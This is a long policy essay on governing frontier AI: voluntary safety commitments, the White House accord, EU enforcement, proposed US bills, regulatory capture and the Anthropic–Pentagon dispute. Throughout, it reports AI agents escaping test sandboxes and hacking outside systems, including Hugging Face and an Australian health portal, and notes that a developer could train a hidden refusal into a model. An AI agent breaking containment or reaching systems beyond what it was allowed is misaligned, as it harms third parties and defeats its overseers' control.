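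Aviation offers a workable compromise. In the United States, claimants cannot use the safety board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. A coalition could give the same protection to the report that a developer sends to the technical office, while still letting courts obtain the developer's logs. Victims should also have a right to learn what an agent did to their systems, because otherwise the protection would leave them worse off.

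The protection should not cover late or false reports. A developer that gave notice within 24 hours could expect a lower penalty for an honest mistake, while a developer that concealed an agent's escape could expect a much higher penalty. Some companies would still say as little as possible, but their engineers would find it easier to argue with a cautious lawyer because they would know that an early warning could help the company in court.

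## Voluntary promises and binding law

California can sue OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI has to obey California's laws, but no court could make the company keep a promise it made at an AI summit. Many of the safety commitments frontier developers have made since 2023, including those in Paris, are promises of this kind.

### When someone breaks a promise

Suppose a developer promises to give an outside evaluator two weeks with every new agent before release, but then gives it only two days. The possible responses depend on whether the promise was voluntary or legally binding.

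A developer might promise to test its AI agents for two weeks and then test them for only two days. If the promise was only a public statement, journalists can report the change, customers can leave and engineers can resign, but a court will not usually order the developer to provide the other 12 days. The law does punish some false statements, so a developer that used the promise to win customers or investors could face a claim for deceiving them. It can reduce that risk by announcing the change before it shortens the tests.

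If a developer breaks a promise in its contract with a Dutch ministry, the ministry can withhold payment, claim damages or cancel. But a hospital that bought the same agent under a contract without that promise has no claim. A national law protects both, because a regulator can fine the developer or keep the agent off the market whoever the customers are.

A treaty binds states, and although it is the most solemn of these promises, it may be harder to enforce than an ordinary commercial contract. If the United States had promised the Netherlands by treaty that American developers would allow two weeks, the Dutch government would have to complain to Washington, which might do nothing. The Netherlands could then suspend its own obligations, or go to an international court if both countries had accepted that court's jurisdiction. Even formal dispute procedures can fail to settle a case. The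 World Trade Organization's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments, so a government that loses a trade dispute can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

### The record of Bletchley and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies made eight safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended these to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights (the parameters) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies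 scored zero.

Those scores measure disclosure, so they may be unfair to a company that protects its models well but doesn't disclose how. But they show that an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies had kept that promise.

Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's risks. Several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Five months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported that Britain's new AI safety institute still could not test most of those models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the promise later in 2024, when they gave the institute early access.

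The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to judge because one of them had a deadline. Sixteen companies promised not to deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, and to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the number of signatories later rose to 20. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, and it released the final version about three months after its own target date.

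It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

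The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publicly explain why. This is sensible because a test from 2024 may be useless now, but it also lets a company weaken its framework without breaking its promise. Companies should share information they cannot publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to provide similar information.

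### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a one-page text, with a second page for signatures, called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later.

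Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
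3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The scheme resembles how large companies check their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed a law in 2002 that required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison and created a body to inspect the auditors. The accord includes the auditors and the board committee but has no equivalent of either measure.

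It also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out, so each company can presumably choose and pay its own. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells audits of AI systems and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is a good one because many private security companies got certificates they did not deserve. Accountants can check a company's books against settled standards, whereas AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

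The results go to the board committee, and the accord does not require companies to publish them or send them to a government. The committee can still be useful if it hears warnings that managers would prefer to ignore. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, so having one is not enough unless the warnings reach it. A committee's independence is also fragile in a company with one dominant owner. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

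Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means that a breach carries no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoers. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers and would be the obvious agency to pursue a company that advertised audits it had not had.

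The companies have one practical reason to keep their promises. Since the order of 12 June, they have known that Trump's administration can make a developer switch off a model within hours, and few of them will want to embarrass him. But this pressure depends on the president's mood, and he could overlook a breach by a friend and punish a critic who had kept every promise.

### The case for the accord and the case against

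The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Londoño does not approve of every voluntary scheme. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models on 4 August, and that the government annoyed smaller developers by keeping it private. Londoño objected that the White House had overlooked the question of what the framework was meant to achieve (Cato Institute, *Cato’s Londoño*). The September accord is public, which makes it better in at least one respect.

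Gadinis (2026) makes a stronger argument for self-regulation in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, published 12 days before the signing. Gadinis argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under the White House's control. The June shutdown makes the fear of White House control easy to understand. But the accord does not provide independent standards, since the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

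Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is hard to answer because a company could meet the accord's written terms by paying a friendly firm to spend one week on its controls. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

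The participants disagree about what they achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu interprets as a claim that the work was finished.

### What the European Union can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

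OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first test of these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

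The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent inside Hugging Face's servers had reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which may not fit OpenAI's tests because the company was trying to keep its agents inside a sandbox.

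The Commission probably has a better case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached customers, than on the unreleased experimental model from the same tests. Developers of the most powerful models on the EU market must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could ask what OpenAI had learned about GPT-5.6 Sol and how the company responded.

An investigation may take years. The Commission opened one into the social network X in December 2023, under a different law, and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI model may be obsolete after two years of investigation, so the power to restrict a model's sale is more useful in an emergency than the power to fine.

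### What 21 countries and the US Congress propose

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of AI before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

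The call for binding rules does not itself create any. Each signatory would still have to pass a law, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, did not sign. EU members such as Germany and the Netherlands are in a better position than the other signatories because they already have the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, but not to wait for government approval.

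American law could do more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. OpenAI was already backing the bill in September, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's stricter MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

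The SAFE AI Act goes furthest but is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would apply from December 2028.

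All three may fail to pass. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has called consensus on AI "elusive", according to Duball.

### Agents that never leave the company

A rule that starts to apply when a company sells a model may miss agents such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

| Instrument | What follows a breach | Does it cover agents used only inside a company? |
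|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Criticism | On paper, because companies should assess risks during training where appropriate |
| White House accord | Criticism, perhaps the president's displeasure | On paper, because the controls apply during training |
| California's law on frontier AI | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Partly. The largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
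| EU AI Act | Fines and limits on sale | Disputed, because of the exemption for research and testing |
| Call by 21 countries | Nothing, since it is a request | Not through its main demand, which is for testing before launch |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The government could block a dangerous model | It would set no binding safety standards for any agent, internal or not |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | The government could refuse approval | Not through its approval rule, which applies to release |
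| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Liability, and the government could block a dangerous model | Largely, because evaluators would work inside companies |

The two sets of promises cover internal agents more clearly than the laws in force do. A company risks little by making a broad promise if nobody can enforce it, while legislators worry about obstructing research and find it easier to regulate sales, which everyone can see.

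Lack of visibility is a weaker excuse for not regulating AI development than it used to be. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment, in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. METR's work inside Anthropic partly supports this claim, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

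### Do promises lead to law or replace it?

Defenders of voluntary commitments say these commitments prepare the way for legislation. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how this can work. Companies promise to do something, work out how to do it, and make it normal practice. If too few of them follow the practice, legislators can make it compulsory and add to it.

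The Seoul frameworks fit this account well. In 2024 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California required the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Some companies say they want more voluntary measures to become law. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* includes the earlier White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a national system. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as the start of a framework he hopes to formalise. The White House accord itself says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

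The 2023 commitments are a less encouraging example. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that when the Biden administration announced them, it also said it intended to pursue bipartisan legislation. That October, Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so promises that companies meant to be temporary have lasted more than three years.

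Critics suspect that the promises helped cause this delay, and there is some evidence that politicians and companies use them to delay binding law. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. In August 2024, three months after Seoul, OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed the bill, and no such federal rules followed.

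But the same companies made the same promises to the whole world, and California and the EU legislated anyway. The EU had begun work on its AI Act in 2021, before the promises existed. Promises evidently cannot stop a legislature determined to act. They probably affect what a law contains more than whether one passes, though a reluctant government can also cite them as a reason not to legislate. Congress might have acted sooner without them, but Trump's opposition to federal rules suggests otherwise.

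A promise can also gain legal force through the courts. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and Wildeford points out that common industry practice can help answer that. Six companies have now agreed that frontier developers should have outside audits. If one of them skips its audit and its agent then wrecks a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers will show the jury the accord as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

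Companies could in turn defend themselves by saying that they did everything the accord asked, but American courts do not have to accept this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case in 1932, an appeal court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

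Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for others to verify their claims or establish who should be liable. This may be why lawyers prefer to rely on a statute where one applies. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a California law against computer hacking.

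### Turning a promise into an obligation

A coalition's members can act without waiting for a treaty by using their existing powers to attach consequences to promises that companies have already made, such as a promise to support independent evaluation.

| Route | Who can start | Rough time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Any government that buys AI | Weeks or months for new contracts, years for existing ones |
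| Sector licences | Regulators of banks, energy or health | Months where they already have the power |
| National law | A legislature | One to five years |
| Conditions on chips | Mainly the United States | Days or months to impose, longer to have much effect |
| Treaty | Governments together | Usually many years |

Procurement is the easiest to start. A ministry can add a clause that lets it cancel the contract if the developer refuses an evaluator promised access. Whether the developer accepts the clause depends on how much it would lose by refusing. Suppose that accepting would mean longer tests, which would cost the developer €100 million a year in delayed sales, and that it makes €20 million a year from each government. It would rather lose one government than accept, but it would accept if nine governments insisted, since refusing would cost it €180 million a year.

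EU law limits what governments can require through public contracts, because the conditions must relate to what they are buying. A Dutch ministry can require tests of the agent it will use, but it cannot easily dictate how OpenAI treats experimental models that the company never sells, so a coalition that wants to govern those models needs a law.

Licences can influence developers through their customers. A bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisor can tell it to use only agents that meet a certain standard. Developers would then have to meet the standard or lose banks as customers. The EU has gone further by letting financial supervisors oversee some technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors could extend this approach to developers whose agents become equally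 important to banks, but it would not cover agents used outside finance, such as in a dental clinic. A new licence for frontier developers would be more thorough but would need legislation.

National law applies to everyone, but how long it takes to come into force varies widely. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. California's law came into force about a year after it was introduced, partly because it requires developers to write much of the detail themselves and then holds them to what they wrote.

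Other countries could copy that idea with a short law that makes a developer follow the safety framework it has published. Companies might respond by promising less. A company that now offers an evaluator two weeks of access might rewrite its framework to offer "reasonable access". The law therefore needs a minimum, such as a set number of days. Governments that signed in Paris need not wait for their legislatures. An authority could recognise a standard this winter and see which companies keep their promise to comply with it.

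Conditions on chip exports are the most forceful option, but few members of a coalition could use them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The department could also require buyers to let evaluators into the data centres. However, export rules apply only to chips that leave the United States, so they would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic at a data centre in Texas.

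The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need, but few people would believe a threat to withhold it over one shortened safety test. Even a credible threat takes time to work, because a developer can keep using the chips it already has.

Treaties usually take the longest. Formal negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in the early 1980s, and it came into force in 1997. But the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents came into force only six months after Chernobyl. The disaster made governments hurry, and negotiators could also work from voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which the IAEA had published the year before.

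## Checks on companies and governments inside a coalition

Procurement clauses, licences and chip controls give governments more power over AI companies, and companies that help write the rules gain some power too. Companies may therefore bend a coalition's rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture), or governments may use the coalition to control the companies and, through their AI, citizens. Events in the United States in the first half of 2026 gave some evidence for both worries.

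### How companies can bend the rules

A regulator can be captured even if everyone involved is honest. If it gets its incident reports, test methods and many of its staff from three developers, it will probably come to see risks much as they do.

The developers may also write the standards before any government does. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. The governments that signed in Paris can "recognise" standards others have written, and a ministry with no AI engineers might recognise the companies' standards because no others were ready.

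Görgen objects that companies with a poor record of reporting should not write the reporting rules. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published. A regulator should ask developers for advice, because they know best what their logs can show, but it should not let them decide what counts as an incident.

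Companies can also support strict rules because those rules hurt competitors more. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear. The usual reply is that a threshold based on computing power exempts small companies, and Anthropic's framework adds a financial threshold.

This reply works for start-ups but not for medium-sized challengers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04% of its revenue, while one that has just passed the framework's $500 million mark pays 4%. Duties that increase gradually with size would reduce the difference. The computing threshold also needs regular review, because computing gets cheaper every year and a fixed threshold therefore covers more companies.

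The accusation is hard to settle by guessing at motives, because a rule can help its author and still be good. It is more useful to ask what its author would give up under the rule. A company gives up little by proposing a test it already runs, so its sincerity is more convincing when it proposes a rule that could delay its own next model.

Companies also spend money to influence legislators. Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Leading the Future, an opposing group whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million.

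### From 90 days to 30

The June 2026 executive order on early government access to AI models is the clearest recent case of a rule that changed after companies objected. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final order cut this to a maximum of 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Chatham House also reports that lobbying preceded the cut.

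Accounts differ on who did the lobbying. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing planned for May. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk denied this and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. It also mentions reports that technology companies wanted a limit of 14 days. If those reports are right, the cut from 90 days to 30 gave the companies 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

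The industry was divided, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the earlier draft. Sacks accused a leading developer of wanting strict rules to hold back its competitors, but in this case the successful pressure was for weaker rules. A coalition needs to guard against both kinds of pressure.

It was reasonable to ask companies how long testing takes. But Trump said he postponed the order because of America's lead over China, which is unrelated to how long a test takes. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks and Transluce's assessment of OpenAI is due to take six, so either would fit into 90 days but not 30. Both are broader than the order's cyber test, for which 30 days may be enough.

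### The Department of War and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their contracts barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, or see directly how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

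The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

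The government has a good argument on the narrower question of who runs the armed forces, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the head of Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the department could have bought a different model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, arguing that the government could stop buying Claude instead of damaging the company's reputation.

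Because the department had used two different laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and so far they disagree.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Early ruling | On 26 March the court suspended the label | On 8 April the court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | On 27 August it found the government's actions unlawful | On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one |
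| Reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and gave it no fair hearing beforehand | The department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing military work |

The California court found the government's evidence weak. The evidence was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority on the Washington court worried that Anthropic might alter Claude's design. Anthropic could do this, for example by training a hidden refusal into the next version, but so could any other developer, and the government has not labelled the others supply chain risks.

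On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' defence work.

The dispute matters for a coalition because the US government would be a company's customer, regulator and fellow member at once. A developer that objected to a testing rule might fear losing an unrelated government contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did the American Civil Liberties Union,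 the libertarian Cato Institute and 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The June directive on contracts

On 5 June Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can make exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two of the president's advisers.

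Chatham House describes this as an instruction to drop companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower, because it concerns what a company is able to do, and Anthropic's limits were written promises that it had no means of enforcing. But an official who wanted to end a contract over such promises could probably cite the memorandum as grounds.

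An army has good reason not to rely on software that its supplier can switch off during a battle. But the policy is in tension with the Paris Declaration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised mechanisms to halt any model operations within their control. If the US military runs its own copy of a model, the developer can keep that promise without being able to stop the copy. The memorandum does require agencies to use systems that they can monitor and correct. A coalition should therefore ask governments to run the same shutdown drills that it asks of developers.

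The memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance, but much surveillance is lawful. Amodei points out that American agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. AI makes this analysis far more revealing, since an agent could combine a person's purchases, journeys and searches to infer their religion or illnesses. A government in a coalition might also get information from another member that its own law forbids it to collect.

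The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, are more favourable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from Biden's policy in the memo, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen notes that nobody has settled who decides what "lawful" means, and wants Congress to write the limits into legislation. Legislation would be better than leaving the limits to Anthropic or the Pentagon, because voters can see what Congress decides and courts can enforce it.

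### Outsiders, conflicts of interest and money

Seats for civil society and independent scientists can restrain both companies and governments, but it is difficult to give the people in those seats any influence. On a board with four seats each for governments, companies and civil society, governments and companies could outvote civil society eight to four. The private security association ICoCA avoids this by requiring votes from every group, but this lets companies block stricter rules. A simpler design would give companies no vote and let the civil society members and scientists see unredacted evidence and publish their objections.

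Outside members can still fail to hold companies and governments to account. A small charity may not have an engineer who understands the evidence, or it may depend on a donor with shares in an AI company. Governments may also appoint their friends as outside members. Civil society organisations should therefore choose their own representatives, who should disclose their funding, and the coalition should pay for technical staff to help them.

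Conflict-of-interest rules mainly address capture. For example, an evaluator might have to wait before joining a company she has tested. If she earns $150,000 a year and a developer offers $400,000, a two-year wait costs her $500,000, so many good engineers would never take the government job. A one-year wait would be easier to accept if it covered only companies she has tested and the government gave her some pay during it. She should also sell any shares in AI companies before she starts.

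A government can remove people it dislikes by misusing rules on former employees of AI developers, as Collin Burns's quick removal from CAISI suggests. The coalition should publish its rules before it appoints anyone and apply them equally to former employees of every developer.

Public funding makes evaluators less dependent on the companies they test, but it also gives ministers more influence over them. If one government paid half of an evaluator's budget, threatening to leave would give that government almost as much power as a veto. Several governments could instead commit money for five years, with each providing no more than perhaps 20% of the budget. They could recover the cost through a compulsory levy on developers, as long as no developer could withhold its share after a bad report. This arrangement would fail if member governments stopped paying, as governments often do with international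 bodies.

### Publication, courts and whistleblowers

When a coalition publishes its decisions, it exposes both favours to companies and threats from governments. It should publish its draft rules, the comments it receives, its reasons for any change and a record of its meetings with companies. A record of meetings would have shown whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he called off the order in May. Lobbyists could still use private dinners and phone calls, so officials would need to face a penalty for leaving contacts out of the record.

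Secrecy is the obvious threat to this safeguard. The directive on contracts has a classified annex, and the June order relies on a classified test. Some secrecy is necessary, because nobody should publish instructions for attacking a power station. But a government can usually disclose that it has blocked a model, what type of danger the model poses, and when the decision expires. A judge or a committee of legislators with security clearance should be able to check the rest.

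Courts are the main protection for a company or citizen against a government. They can act quickly, as the California court did when it suspended the Pentagon's label after less than a month. But they tend to defer to the government on national security, and in April the Washington court was reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits, but a start-up with the same complaint might have had to give in.

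No court has authority over a whole coalition, so each member would need to let people challenge its decisions in its own country, including decisions not to act. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing action by a government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Someone whose benefits an official had stopped could then have an equally capable agent check the official's reasoning. This would be expensive if the government used its best models for routine cases, but the expense might discourage officials from doing so.

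Whistleblowers can reveal information that publication and lawsuits do not. When OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a report that Görgen cites. An employee in that position needs a way to reach a government evaluator without asking her employer.

A civil servant who discovers illegal surveillance has a harder problem, because the office that receives her complaint may belong to the government that is breaking the law. She can't safely take secret documents to another member of the coalition, since her own country might prosecute her as a spy. She needs a court or legislative committee that has the power to receive classified evidence. The governments in Paris promised secure channels for reporting concerns about systemic risks, but those channels won't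 protect people like her unless they also cover misuse by governments.

### Competition law and governance inside companies

Competition law can stop developers from using a coalition to form a cartel. Developers need to exchange details of jailbreaks and accidents, but not prices or customer lists. Legal protection for cooperation on safety should therefore apply only to specific kinds of information, and should require an official at meetings and a written record. If development has to slow down, a government should order it publicly rather than leave companies to agree on it among themselves.

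Companies can capture a standards body by packing its membership. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against a competing plastic product, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the companies were not immune from antitrust law. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI should expect similar antitrust scrutiny if it adopts tests that only its founders can afford.

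American antitrust law offers much less protection when companies lobby a government directly, because they can generally lobby together even for a rule that would hurt competitors. Competition authorities can also abuse their powers. A president who disliked a developer could have it investigated for talking to competitors about safety, while ignoring the same conversations between developers the president favored.

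Companies can restrain themselves through their own governance. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares and can choose a majority of the company's board. This could make it easier to delay a profitable model for a safety test, since directors chosen by the trust have less to fear from impatient shareholders. It might also help the company resist an improper government demand, although it could not stop a government from labeling the company a supply chain risk.

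Such a body depends on managers for information, and its powers may not be permanent. Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Formal power may also not be enough. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Amodei accepts that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further than the trust. One inexpensive step would be for government evaluators to send their reports directly to the trustees or independent directors, who would then have to tell the evaluators whenever managers released a model against their advice.
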